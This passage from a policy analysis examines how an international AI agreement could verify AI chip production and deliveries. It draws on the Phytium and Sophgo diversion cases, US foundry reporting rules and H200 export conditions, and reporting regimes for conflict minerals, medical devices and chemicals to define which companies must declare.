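Some customers also hide their identities on purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that Chinese and other buyers have persistently tried to evade its controls through intermediaries and shell companies. A foundry can check each customer's name against a list of banned companies, but a new shell company would pass that check.

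After delivery, the foundry knows even less. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* states, among its legal risks, that the company's role in the supply chain "inherently limits" what it can know about the use or user of products containing its chips. It adds that TSMC cannot fully ensure that its business partners or others will not divert them. TSMC faced a US investigation at the time, so it had a reason to stress how little it could know. But the claim is plausible, because a foundry has usually finished its work well before anyone installs the chip in a data centre.

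Jackson (2025), in *TSMC*, reports that TSMC cannot tell from the design information who designed a chip. This is a stronger claim than the one in the annual report, which concerns what happens to chips downstream. TSMC does know who ordered them.

In May 2025, US investigators trying to find out where chips had gone asked the chips' designer, Nvidia, for its records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, according to a joint statement by the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 for possible export violations. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected it the same month. The departments did not disclose what Nvidia's records contained, and in November 2026 they still described the case as a criminal investigation,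 not a proven offence.

The investigators could not have answered their question from TSMC's production records, since Megaspeed was not buying wafers. Nvidia's records might not have been enough either, because Nvidia sells many chips to server makers that resell them, and its knowledge of those indirect sales depends on what the server makers tell it.

### What the customer has ordered and what it has in stock

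A foundry knows its own future bookings, so an agreement could add them to a manufacturer-only declaration, which would otherwise cover only output. But if a designer moved next year's order from TSMC to a foundry outside the agreement, TSMC would see only a cancellation and might not know whether the designer had abandoned the chip.

The designer knows which wafers, packaging slots and memory stacks belong to the same product. If a designer reserves enough logic wafers for a million accelerators but packaging for only half a million, it may have overestimated demand, or it may have arranged the rest of the packaging elsewhere. Inspectors would have to ask the designer which it was.

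A foundry does not know how many of the dies it has delivered are still in a customer's stock. If it delivered 100,000, it knows only that the customer has at most that many left. The customer may have sold them all, or it may be keeping them to package later. A limit on this year's wafer production would not stop the customer from assembling chips from last year's dies.

A packaging house could declare the dies it stores for customers. But once a customer moves its dies to its own warehouse, no manufacturer has a current count of them.

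### Phytium, Alchip and TSMC

Phytium is a Chinese designer of processors for servers and personal computers. Its chips are not AI accelerators, so an AI agreement might not cover them, but their supply chain was similar to that of a custom AI chip. Alchip handled the last stage of the design and dealt with TSMC's factories on Phytium's behalf.

In April 2021 the Washington Post reported that Phytium's chips powered a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (reposted by University of Colorado Boulder, 2021). A Chinese major general runs the centre. Former US officials and Western analysts told the newspaper that the computer simulated the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles, which could include missiles. The trade in Phytium's chips was legal at the time.

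Phytium did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Alchip's chief financial officer, Daniel Wang, said Phytium had signed an agreement that its chips were not for military use and had told Alchip that its clients were civilians. TSMC said it was not aware of any of its products being destined for a military end use. It also told the Taipei Times (2021) that it had a rigorous export-control system and procedures for spotting abnormal transactions. Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, said that as far as the government knew, none of the end uses was military.

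Ou Si-fu, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told the same newspaper that he could not speak about Phytium specifically. In general, he said, Taiwanese chips in Chinese military equipment would be "hard to trace", because people can buy a chip off the shelf for one purpose and use it for another.

The US government put Phytium and six other Chinese organisations on its Entity List on 8 April 2021. Companies need a licence to send anyone on the list goods covered by US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) that it listed the seven because they were involved in activities supporting China's military, its military modernisation or its weapons programmes.

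Immediately after the listing, Phytium could still buy from TSMC, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, according to Caixin Global's *US adds 7 Chinese supercomputing companies to export ban list* (2021). TSMC nevertheless stopped taking new orders from Phytium but would complete existing ones, another unnamed source told Feng and Pan (2021) in *US-China tech war*. The China Project's *Alibaba’s silicon chip in the age of hypersonic missiles* attributes the decision to political considerations rather than a legal duty.

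Alchip went further, saying on 13 April that it had stopped shipments to Phytium and suspended planned production for the company (Taipei Times, 2021). Phytium had provided about 39% of Alchip's revenue in 2020, or roughly $97 million. That sum probably includes design fees, so it cannot be converted into a number of chips. A day later, Alchip was still asking its American lawyers whether US export rules covered its products (Taipei Times, 2021).

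If these accounts are right, TSMC may have kept finishing wafers for Phytium after Alchip stopped delivering the chips. A TSMC production report would have listed those chips as made, but inspectors would have needed Alchip's stock and delivery figures to find out whether they were in a warehouse in Taiwan or on their way to China.

The South China Morning Post reported that Phytium would now have to supply its server products from an existing stockpile of 7-nanometre chips. TSMC could have calculated the maximum size of that stockpile from its past production, but only Phytium knew how many chips were left.

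An honest declaration from Alchip would have named Phytium as the end customer and listed the orders, stocks and deliveries. TSMC already knew the name, at least by April 2021, but it would have helped inspectors if TSMC's report had listed only Alchip. Alchip could have reported only what Phytium had told it about how the chips would be used, so even an honest declaration could have been wrong on that point. An honest declaration from Phytium would have been much more useful, because Phytium knew who bought its chips. If it sold them through distributors, inspectors would have had to ask the distributors too.

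Phytium could have declared the right number of chips but falsely listed civilian buyers. Its totals would have matched those of Alchip and TSMC, so comparing the three reports would not have revealed the false information.

Public records could have contradicted it. Scientists at the aerodynamics centre noted in 2018 and 2019 papers about their supercomputer that they had used Phytium's 1500 and 2000 series chips. The papers place the chips in a centre that was already on the Entity List, though they do not discuss hypersonic weapons. Chinese business registrations showed that one of Phytium's founders was the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which the National University of Defense Technology runs. The United States had put both organisations on the Entity List in 2015. Alchip had mentioned work with "China's National Supercomputing Center" in a 2018 news release. The Washington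 Post found all of this without access to any company's order records.

Cadence, an American supplier of design software, had more evidence in its private files. Its customer Central South CAD Center was an alias for the same defence university, according to the US Department of Justice's *Information*, a charging document from July 2025. Cadence's database gave the customer's address as 54 Beiya Road, Changsha, while the university's campus was at 54 Deya Road.

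Cadence stopped dealing with the supposed CAD centre in September 2020 because of its links to the university. It then allowed the centre to transfer its contracts to Phytium, after checking that Phytium was a legally separate company. It put Phytium on hold on 31 March 2021, eight days before the US listing. In the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), Cadence admitted that the facts in the charging document were true.

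The contracts connected Phytium to a university led by China's Central Military Commission. They did not prove that any particular chip went to the military, and the Justice Department described Phytium as distinct from the university. Inspectors might not have found the connection by asking Cadence's head office, because some employees of its Chinese subsidiary had hidden from the company's export-compliance staff that the goods for the CAD centre were really going to the university or the military.

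### Sophgo, TSMC and Huawei

The second case did involve an AI chip. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and extended the restrictions to chips from foreign manufacturers in 2020. In 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart to study them, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and found a die that TSMC had made.

A person familiar with the matter described the discovery to Reuters, whose report appeared in The Edge Malaysia. TechInsights alerted TSMC, which notified the US government in October 2024 and stopped shipping to one of its customers at about the same time. TechInsights (2025) later confirmed publicly that it had analysed the 910B's package and die, but did not say what it found.

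The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining equipment. The two sources in Republic World's *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor* (2024) said Sophgo had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the die in Huawei's processor. Reuters could not determine how the die had reached Huawei.

Sophgo denied any involvement. *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*, by Clarke, reports a statement on Sophgo's website in which the company said it had never had any direct or indirect business with Huawei and had given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove this. TSMC told investors that one type of chip it had made for a customer "might have been diverted" to a restricted organisation or built into that organisation's product. It did not name the customer or the organisation.

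BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe* cites an outside estimate by Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, that TSMC made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably ended up with Huawei. If each finished processor needed two of these chips, even half that number would have been enough for about 750,000 processors.

The US government responded in November 2024 by ordering TSMC to stop shipping AI chips at 7 nanometres or finer to Chinese customers, according to Evertiq's *US orders TSMC to halt shipments of advanced AI chips to China*. In January 2025 it added Sophgo and 15 other organisations to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security accused Sophgo and others of acting at Beijing's behest to advance Chinese chip production, which is not the same as finding that Sophgo had supplied Huawei. Taiwan News reported that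 the Commerce Department had also cited a risk of diversion to Huawei as a concern about the listed companies. Sophgo continued to deny any dealings with Huawei.

Two sources told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC could also face a penalty of $1 billion or more. When *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) summarised that report, it was unclear how or when the case would end.

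TSMC would have known the process, the number of wafers, the die size and the customer's name. It could have declared all of Sophgo's wafers correctly without giving inspectors any reason to suspect a link to Huawei. Sophgo was not on the Entity List when it placed the orders, so a check of its name would have found nothing. Whatever procedures TSMC had for spotting abnormal transactions, it seems to have learned of the problem only when TechInsights took the processor apart.

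The contents of an honest declaration from Sophgo would have depended on whether its denial is true. If Sophgo knowingly supplied Huawei, an honest declaration would have named Huawei or a go-between and ended the scheme, but a company in that position would have been very unlikely to file one. If the denial is true, Sophgo must have sold or passed the dies to someone else, or otherwise lost control of them. Its declaration would then have named the next company in the chain or shown that dies were missing, giving inspectors a lead for tracing them that TSMC's records could not have provided.

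Sophgo could have falsely declared that the dies were still in its stock, or it could have invented buyers for them. Either way, its figures for orders and receipts would have matched TSMC's figures for production and deliveries. BIS's worry about customers who misdescribe their chips also applies here, since Sophgo could have reported the correct number of dies but described them as parts for a less powerful product.

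The claim about stock would have been easier to disprove. If the dies were about the size of an H100's, three million would fill at least 50,000 wafers. Factories usually move wafers in carriers of 25, so Sophgo would have needed some 2,000 full carriers, or the equivalent in trays of cut dies. An inspector who visited the warehouse would almost certainly have noticed if they were missing.

Invented buyers would have been harder to expose. The dies needed packaging, so a packaging house must have received them, and its records should show who sent the dies and who collected the finished processors. If the packaging house was in China and outside the agreement, inspectors might not have had access to those records, but they could still have asked each supposed buyer to show them the chips.

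Payments would have left another record. Under US export rules, a fine can be up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a $1 billion penalty would imply sales of at least $500 million. Sophgo would have had to pay TSMC and presumably recover the money from someone. Its bank records and audited accounts might have shown who paid it, unless the money also passed through a shell company.

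The evidence came from Huawei's own Ascend 910B. TechInsights could show that one contained a die from TSMC, and TSMC could match the die to Sophgo's order. But a teardown requires someone to obtain a processor first, and examining one processor does not show how many others contain the same die. By the time of this teardown, if Heim's estimate is right, TSMC had already made nearly three million of the dies. A stock inspection at Sophgo could have revealed the problem while TSMC was still making them.

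## US rules that already draw designers into reporting

The US Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its rules for foundries in January 2025, about three months after TSMC told the US government about the die in Huawei's processor. Under the new rule, which lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule, some designers must give the foundry information about themselves. Each quarter, the foundry forwards this information to the government with the number of AI chips those designers bought. The quarterly report does not cover a designer's stocks, bookings or deliveries. The US government did ask about production capacity in two other measures, a 2021 questionnaire and a 2026 rule on exports to China.

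### How the foundry rule works

The rule applies to logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, and to chips whose transistors stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat in it. That takes in many phone and server processors as well as AI accelerators. When a foundry or packaging house wants to export such a chip, it must presume that the chip is a data-centre AI chip of the most tightly controlled kind. The customer's assurance is not enough to rebut the presumption. The exporter can overcome it in one of three ways:

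- The chip's designer has "approved" or "authorised" status.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging house on a US list of approved companies packages the chip and gives the same attestation. The original list had 24 names, including Amkor, ASE and TSMC itself.

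For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The agency's explanation gives no figure for 2028.

The exporter can count transistors without the design file by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, the 30-billion limit allows 300 square millimetres of silicon, a little over a third of an H100's die. Two dies of 200 square millimetres would each be under the limit, but a package containing both would exceed it. Counting the whole package closes the loophole of ordering small dies and combining them later, as long as the packaging house reports honestly.

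A large AI accelerator has far more than 30 billion transistors, so neither attestation can cover it. Its exporter has to rely on the designer's status or treat the chip as controlled. That status does not exempt a real AI chip from export controls, but it lets the foundry accept the designer's own performance figures.

The rule would probably have stopped Sophgo's orders without any report from Sophgo. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been approved or authorised, and a large 7-nanometre die would have exceeded the transistor limit, so TSMC would have needed a licence whatever Sophgo told it about performance. A definition based on what factories can measure therefore works better against this kind of deception than a second declaration.

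### Approved and authorised designers

Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted and put on a public list. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek, Microsoft and Meta. Officials looked at each company's export-control record, history of buying advanced chips, ownership and headquarters location. Applicants must describe their ownership and record-keeping, and promptly report any material change.

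Designers can qualify as authorised without that vetting if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that the United States considers low-risk, and if neither they nor their ultimate parent company is based in Macau or an embargoed country. They must also agree to give the foundry the information it needs for its quarterly report.

Neither Alchip nor Global Unichip was on the first list. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 740—Approved Integrated Circuit Designers* (2025), a copy of the list from June 2025, has the same 33 names. Both companies are Taiwanese, so each could use authorised status if it met the ownership condition and agreed to supply the information. Global Unichip would give that information to TSMC, its largest shareholder.

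Authorised status was supposed to become temporary on 13 April 2026, but six days earlier the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to 31 December 2026. From then on, a designer without approval can be authorised only for the 180 days after it applies for approval. If Alchip applied on the last day of 2026, its status would expire at the end of June 2027. It would then need approval, or a licence wherever US rules require one for its large accelerators.

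The agency wanted to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process applications. It estimated that the extension would add 20 approved designers and 385 hours of paperwork, or about 19 hours each. Agencies tend to underestimate such paperwork, but even several times that figure would be a small burden for a company that orders advanced chips.

It is less clear whose status counts when a design-service firm places the order. Amazon is an approved designer, and Alchip orders some of its Trainium chips. If Amazon is the designer under the rule, its approval overcomes the presumption. If Alchip's layout work makes Alchip the designer, whether the presumption is overcome depends on Alchip's status.

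### What the foundry reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 743*, as it stood in March 2026, gives the contents of the quarterly report. The foundry has 30 days after the end of each quarter to send in:

- its own name and address
- the authorised designer's name, address and contact person
- a completed vetting form on that designer
- for each category of AI chip it sold to the designer in that quarter, who designed the chip, the product name, the model number if known, and the quantity

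The report therefore names the chip's designer separately from the authorised designer that bought the chip. Usually they will be the same company. But if Alchip bought chips for a client and the foundry treated the client as the designer, the government would learn the client's name even though it was not on the order.

The vetting form has 21 yes-or-no questions. A "yes" is a warning sign, and the foundry has to explain how it resolved the matter before going ahead with the sale.

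| Part of the form | What the foundry must find out |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy of the designer | Whether it has no website; whether the website's location or the phone number's country code fails to match its address; whether its email lacks the company's domain; whether its address is invalid; whether a supposedly civilian company shares an address with a military site; whether public records contradict its account of its business |
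| Screening | Whether its name or address appears on the US government's combined list of restricted parties; whether its senior managers or technical leaders overlap with a listed organisation |
| Other parties | Whether any parent, subsidiary or ultimate owner has its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country, or appears on the list; whether anyone else in the transaction is based in those places |
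| General warning signs | Whether the stated use does not fit the business; whether the quantity does not fit the company's size; whether the goods are going to a freight forwarder, or through several in third countries; whether the designer has refused to answer questions about users and uses; whether invoices name other parties; whether it is paying too much; whether money is coming from uninvolved third countries |

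In the Phytium case, if TSMC had filled in the form for Alchip, the question about other parties in embargoed countries would have brought up Phytium's name. But the United States had not yet listed Phytium and the trade was legal, so TSMC could have resolved the warning truthfully and carried on. It is also quite normal for a design-service firm to have an invoice that names another company, so an official would learn less from a "yes" to that question than they would for an ordinary customer.

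The answer to the address question depends on how carefully the foundry searches. An exact-match search would have missed the link between Cadence's supposed CAD centre and the defence university, because Cadence's database had a slightly different street name.

The designer supplies most of the facts about its identity, but the foundry supplies the quantity. The government therefore receives figures with customers' names attached but has no second set to check them against, so nothing in the form would contradict a foundry that left out a thousand chips. The rule does show that a government can get foundries to report AI chips by designer within a month of each quarter's end. A manufacturer-only declaration could require the same, which would improve on a production total.

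### The exemption for the largest designers

Foundries do not have to file these reports for approved designers, so the reports leave out the customers that order the most AI chips. In the Morgan Stanley estimates from May 2026, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Amazon's Annapurna, MediaTek and Marvell account for about 1,424,000 of the 1,479,000 CoWoS wafers, or 96%. All six are approved designers or belong to one. Alchip, Global Unichip and unnamed customers account for the rest. The 96% is only a rough measure of the share of AI chips missing from the reports, because some CoWoS wafers carry networking chips and some AI chips use other packaging, but the reports clearly miss most of the market.

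The exemption makes sense for export control because the US government worries about unfamiliar companies that might be fronts, and it can use licence applications and trade data to see some of what approved designers do. Foundries must still vet these customers, and the agency can impose reporting on an approved designer that becomes a concern. The exemption would make much less sense in an agreement between rivals. Chinese inspectors would have no reason to accept Washington's opinion that Nvidia is trustworthy, and they would want to see Nvidia's figures more than any other designer's.

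The Bureau of Industry and Security said it placed the reporting duty on foundries because only a few of them can make controlled AI chips, while they serve a much larger number of designers and packaging houses. Collecting reports from foundries therefore keeps the burden low, and the agency thought foundries were in the best position to provide information about possible diversion. It presented the rule as a response to public comments in which companies asked for more detailed guidance on checking whether a chip exceeds the performance thresholds.

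The argument about numbers is good for advanced chips in general, since hundreds of companies may order them, but weaker for AI accelerators. If six companies account for some 96% of the relevant packaging, asking those six to report as well would add little administrative work. The remaining 4% is about 55,000 wafers, enough for several hundred thousand large accelerators, and a company that wanted to hide its purchases would presumably try to be among the small customers. Exempting small designers would therefore leave a gap in reporting, as the US exemption does for large ones.

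### The November 2026 changes

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption. The rule affects chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised. It took effect on 19 November and is open to public comment until 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

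Attestations by foundries and packaging houses no longer work for designers in certain countries, according to the Korean trade newspaper article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). The countries are China, Russia and others in three US risk groups, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Designers whose ultimate parent is based in one of these countries can't use the attestations either. The purpose is to stop Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia from splitting an AI chip into parts that each stay below the transistor limit and having them made in South Korea or Taiwan. Small and medium-sized designers had been the main users of the attestations, and 이 expected Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging houses to suffer.

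Together, the rules appear to put designers in the following positions:

| Designer | How its chips can overcome the presumption | Quarterly report by the foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and other approved designers | Approved status | No |
| Alchip and Global Unichip, if not yet approved | Authorised status, temporary after 2026; attestations for smaller chips | Yes, while they use authorised status |
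| A designer based in Singapore, with no approval | None until it obtains approval | No |
| A designer headquartered in China | None, because it cannot obtain approval | No |

The last two rows show the limits of the reporting system. The government requires licences for these designers, so it may learn about a planned sale from an application, but the foundry's quarterly report does not cover that sale. An agreement that included China could not treat Chinese designers this way, because it would need figures from Huawei and Cambricon as much as from Nvidia.

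The November rule also weakened one source of pressure by cancelling a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips that the government had adopted in January 2025 but never enforced. A foundry may now be able to deliver a presumed AI chip in many low-risk countries without a licence, which would give designers there less to gain from authorised status.

Designers that sell AI chips may have to report more than before. AI chips bound for the five newly restricted countries now need a licence, but companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. If Nvidia exported accelerators to an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia, it would have to report the shipment to use the exemption. TSMC could not supply that information from its production records. If a server maker were the exporter instead, it would presumably file the report.

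### Certifying foundry capacity for exports to China

The H200 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with more and faster memory. Until January 2026 US officials normally refused licences to export it to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below two limits: a total processing performance of 21,000, which is a measure of arithmetic speed that also reflects the precision of the calculations, and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The chips also had to be on sale in the United States already. The main conditions for an exporter are:

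- It must state how many units of the product it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States, and give the chip's specifications.
- It must certify, with supporting data, that US supply is sufficient and that exports will not delay any existing or new order for US use, allowing for normal lead times.
- It must certify that production for China will not divert foundry capacity anywhere in the world that would otherwise make chips at a similar or more advanced node for US users.
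- Its total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its shipments for use in the United States.
- The sale must comply with the other US restrictions on military and other prohibited users and uses.
- The recipient must have adequate security and must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The exporter must list remote users based in China, Russia and six other places, or with parent companies there.
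- An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before export, though it may test a representative sample that it chooses itself.

Checking the 50% limit requires information a foundry does not have. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s for use in the United States, it could export up to 200,000 to China and Macau. TSMC knows how many H200 dies it made, but the limit depends on where the finished chips went. Even Nvidia would have to ask server makers where some of the chips ended up.

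The capacity condition is much harder to check, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Nvidia uses 5,000 wafers to make H200s for China while TSMC's production lines are full. Without that order, Nvidia might have used the wafers for newer accelerators for American customers. TSMC might also have offered them to AMD, or to a customer that sells nothing in the United States. The exports would have taken capacity from US users in only some of these cases. If Nvidia already had the H200s in stock, exporting them would divert no new capacity.

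To judge the certification, officials would need Nvidia's stock records and wafer allocation plans, and TSMC would have to tell them who else was waiting for capacity. It is also unclear whether "foundry capacity" includes advanced packaging. If it means only wafer fabrication, an exporter could truthfully certify that it had diverted no wafers while using CoWoS packaging capacity that American customers wanted.

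The agency says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It expected the new policy to add about 100 licence applications a year. US law generally keeps export licence applications confidential, so outsiders cannot see the supporting data or judge how strictly officials check it.

The rule sets a precedent for a government to require figures on capacity and deliveries from a chip seller, and to refuse a licence if the seller does not provide them. Sellers choose to provide these figures because they want to export, so a designer that sold only to domestic customers would never have to certify anything, and a company that used its own chips might not either. Each certification covers only one product, so it would not give inspectors a list of everything a designer had reserved.

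### The 2021 questionnaire

The Commerce Department had already asked designers about their orders and inventories during the pandemic chip shortage. In September 2021 it published a list of questions for companies to answer voluntarily by 8 November. One set of questions was for designers, manufacturers, packaging companies, suppliers and distributors, and another was for companies that bought chips.

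The department asked the first group which kinds of chips and process nodes they handled, which products had the largest backlogs, and where each was manufactured and packaged. It asked for each product's three largest customers and their share of sales. It also asked about lead times, about stocks of finished, unfinished and incoming goods, and about how each company divided supply when demand exceeded capacity. Buyers had to say which chips they struggled to obtain, how many they had bought, and how many they would order if supply were unlimited.

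These questions come closer to a designer declaration than anything in the later export rules. They covered stocks and orders and went to both buyers and sellers, so officials could in principle have compared the two sides' accounts of the same transactions. But the department was looking for bottlenecks, not missing chips. Companies reported stocks in days of supply, which is useful for studying a shortage but not for counting goods. Five days of supply could be a thousand chips for one company and a million for another.

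The department received more than 150 responses, including from most of the large chipmakers, and published its findings in January 2022. Buyers' median stock of the chips in shortest supply had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Median demand was up to 17% higher than in 2019, and factories were running at more than 90% of capacity. The department concluded that the main problem was a lack of manufacturing capacity. It did not publish a reconciliation of individual companies' figures.

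Customer names were the most contentious issue. South Korea's government passed on its chipmakers' worries about trade secrets, and TSMC promised its customers that it would not disclose customer-specific information. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that the government could compel answers if too few companies cooperated. TSMC responded by the deadline but said its response contained no data on specific customers.

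Inspectors would need those names to match a designer's receipts with a foundry's deliveries, although the department could diagnose a shortage without them. A voluntary request had failed to get them from the largest foundry.

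## Who would have to declare, and what

An agreement would have to state which companies must declare customers' names. Nvidia is the obvious declarant for its own accelerators. The choice is harder when one company specifies a chip, another orders it and a third pays for it. If the agreement defined the declarant carelessly, each company could truthfully say that the duty fell on one of the others.

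### Four possible tests

An agreement could assign the duty to declare to whoever owns the design, is named on the foundry's order, owns the unfinished goods, or controls the specification. The table applies each test to Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, as far as their contract arrangements are public.

| Test | Google's TPU | Amazon's Trainium |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the design | Catches Google, and perhaps Broadcom for the circuits it contributes; may miss MediaTek | Catches Amazon, and perhaps Marvell; probably misses Alchip |
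| Customer of record | Catches Broadcom and probably MediaTek; misses Google | Catches Annapurna (and so Amazon), Alchip and probably Marvell; misses Amazon for the chips that the other two order |
| Owns the unfinished goods | Probably catches Broadcom and MediaTek; misses Google until delivery | Probably catches Amazon for the chips Annapurna orders; unclear for the rest |
| Controls the specification | Catches Google; may miss Broadcom and MediaTek | Catches Amazon; may miss Alchip and Marvell |

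Ownership of the design is a poor test of who counts as the designer, because an accelerator usually contains circuits from several owners. VeriSilicon could count as part-owner of every chip that contains one of its licensed circuit blocks, even if it had never ordered any. A company could also move its design rights to a subsidiary outside the agreement without changing anything at the factory.

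The customer of record is the easiest declarant to check, because every order has one and the foundry knows its name. But if only customers of record had to declare, a company could avoid the duty by ordering through someone else. Google, for example, would have nothing to declare for its TPUs.

Unfinished goods can change owners without the dies being moved. A bank that financed production could become the owner, and so the declarant, without having anyone who could fill in the form. The memory in a package may also belong to a different company from the dies beside it.

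The company that controls a chip's specification is the one that wanted the chip, even if the orders are rerouted through another firm. Control is hard to prove, however, because the evidence is in contracts and emails. For a jointly developed chip such as OpenAI's Jalapeño, inspectors could argue at length about which company was in control.

None of the tests covers every company with useful records. For TPUs, an agreement would need figures from both Google, which knows how many it wants and where it will install them, and Broadcom, which knows what it has ordered and what is still in production.

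### Conflict minerals and "some actual influence"

US law already deals with companies that have their products made by others. One example is the conflict-minerals rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US-listed companies. Congress wanted companies to disclose whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profited from mining. The rule applies when one of these minerals is "necessary to the functionality or production" of a product that a company manufactures or contracts to have manufactured.

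As WilmerHale's *Conflict Minerals* explains, the rule leaves "contract to manufacture" undefined. The SEC's guidance instead considers how much influence a company has over a product's materials, parts and components. The threshold is low. According to a fact sheet from the SEC, "some actual influence" over the manufacturing is enough, depending on the circumstances. Some companies had asked for a test of "substantial" influence, but the SEC refused, as IAS Plus' *Heads Up — SEC issues final rule on conflict minerals* reports. It did give examples of involvement that would not count:

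- putting a logo or brand on a generic product
- only servicing or maintaining a product that someone else made
- negotiating contract terms that do not directly concern the manufacturing

The phrase also covers manufacturers that contract out components of their own products, according to Mondaq (2012).

Google, Amazon and Broadcom would all easily pass this test. But a cloud company that persuaded Nvidia to change one feature of a standard accelerator might pass it too. An AI agreement would therefore need a higher threshold or a clear exemption for buyers of standard products.

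The SEC's conflict minerals rule would miss some companies because it applies only to those that file reports with the SEC. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Releases Final Conflict Minerals Rules with Broad Implications* notes that these include foreign issuers and smaller companies. TSMC files with the SEC, but Alchip and Huawei do not. SEC staff guidance from 2013 also excludes equipment that a company has made to provide a service and then keeps. The exclusion seems to cover a TPU in one of Google's own data centres. An AI agreement that copied it would leave out most of the chips that cloud companies design for themselves.

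The SEC does not prevent double counting and does not need to, because the reports concern where minerals came from and nobody adds up the quantities. Google, Broadcom and TSMC could all report on the gold in the same chip. Each company is liable for its own report, including to investors who relied on a false statement in it. If neither the company that ordered a product nor its manufacturer files with the SEC, the product goes unreported without anyone breaking the rule.

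### Medical devices and companies that make nothing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical-device companies to register. Its regulations extend this duty to a company that "develops specifications for a device that is to be manufactured by a second party" and then distributes the device commercially. The FDA calls such a company, which may have no factory, a specification developer.

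The contract manufacturer also has to register and list the device. Each company states its role in its listing, such as specification developer or contract manufacturer. If the device needed FDA clearance or approval, the listing also includes the application number, so officials can see that two entries concern the same product. The register does not record production volumes, so nobody can count a device twice.

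Each company must register itself, even if the other has done so. If an establishment fails to register, the devices it makes are legally "misbranded", and selling them in interstate commerce is an offence. The specification developer therefore has a strong reason to check that its manufacturer has registered.

This definition fits Google's role in the TPU well, except for the distribution condition. Google mostly installs TPUs in its own data centres and rents out computing time, so its lawyers could argue that it does not distribute them. An AI agreement would have to explicitly cover chips for a company's own use. It would also have to name intermediaries, because Alchip could say that Amazon sets the specifications and TSMC does the manufacturing.

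### Chemicals and shared liability

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects production figures for industrial chemicals every four years. Because these reports include quantities, the EPA had to deal with both double counting and missing reports.

Its rule treats a chemical as "co-manufactured" if one company produces it under contract exclusively for another, and the customer specifies the chemical and controls "the total amount produced and the basic technology for the plant process". Both companies then count as manufacturers.

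The EPA avoids double counting by having the two companies submit one joint report. The contracting company starts the report, and the producer adds the information it holds about production. Alternatively, they can agree in writing that the producer will complete the whole report. If neither reports, the EPA can hold both liable, so neither can safely assume the other has reported.

A custom AI chip would meet most of these conditions. TSMC makes TPU dies only for Google's use, and Google specifies the chip and decides, through Broadcom, how many to order. But Google does not control TSMC's manufacturing process, which is one of TSMC's most valuable secrets. Almost no chip designer would qualify if an agreement copied the EPA's wording exactly, so the agreement would have to drop the condition about plant technology.

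A single joint report would also defeat much of the purpose of a second declaration. If Broadcom and TSMC filled in one form together, they would probably settle any disagreement before inspectors saw it. The EPA's rule on liability is worth copying, but chip factories and their customers should file separately.

### A definition for AI chips

An agreement could combine the order test with the specification test. A company would be a designer-declarant for an AI chip if it met either condition:

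1. It is the customer of record for the chip's logic wafers or advanced packaging.
2. It sets the chip's specification and has another company arrange production, whether it will sell the chips or use them itself.

A company "sets the specification" if it has the final say over what the chip must do and the supplier does not offer the chip for general sale. A cloud company that buys standard Nvidia accelerators would not be a declarant, even if it had asked Nvidia for changes. VeriSilicon would not be a declarant just for licensing a circuit block, but it would be if it ordered the wafers. If Broadcom places the orders for Jalapeño, it and OpenAI would both be declarants, so inspectors would not have to decide which was the real designer.

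The customer of record would report all stocks of unfinished goods until delivery, regardless of who owned them, and would name the owner. This would include any stocks it had sold to a bank.

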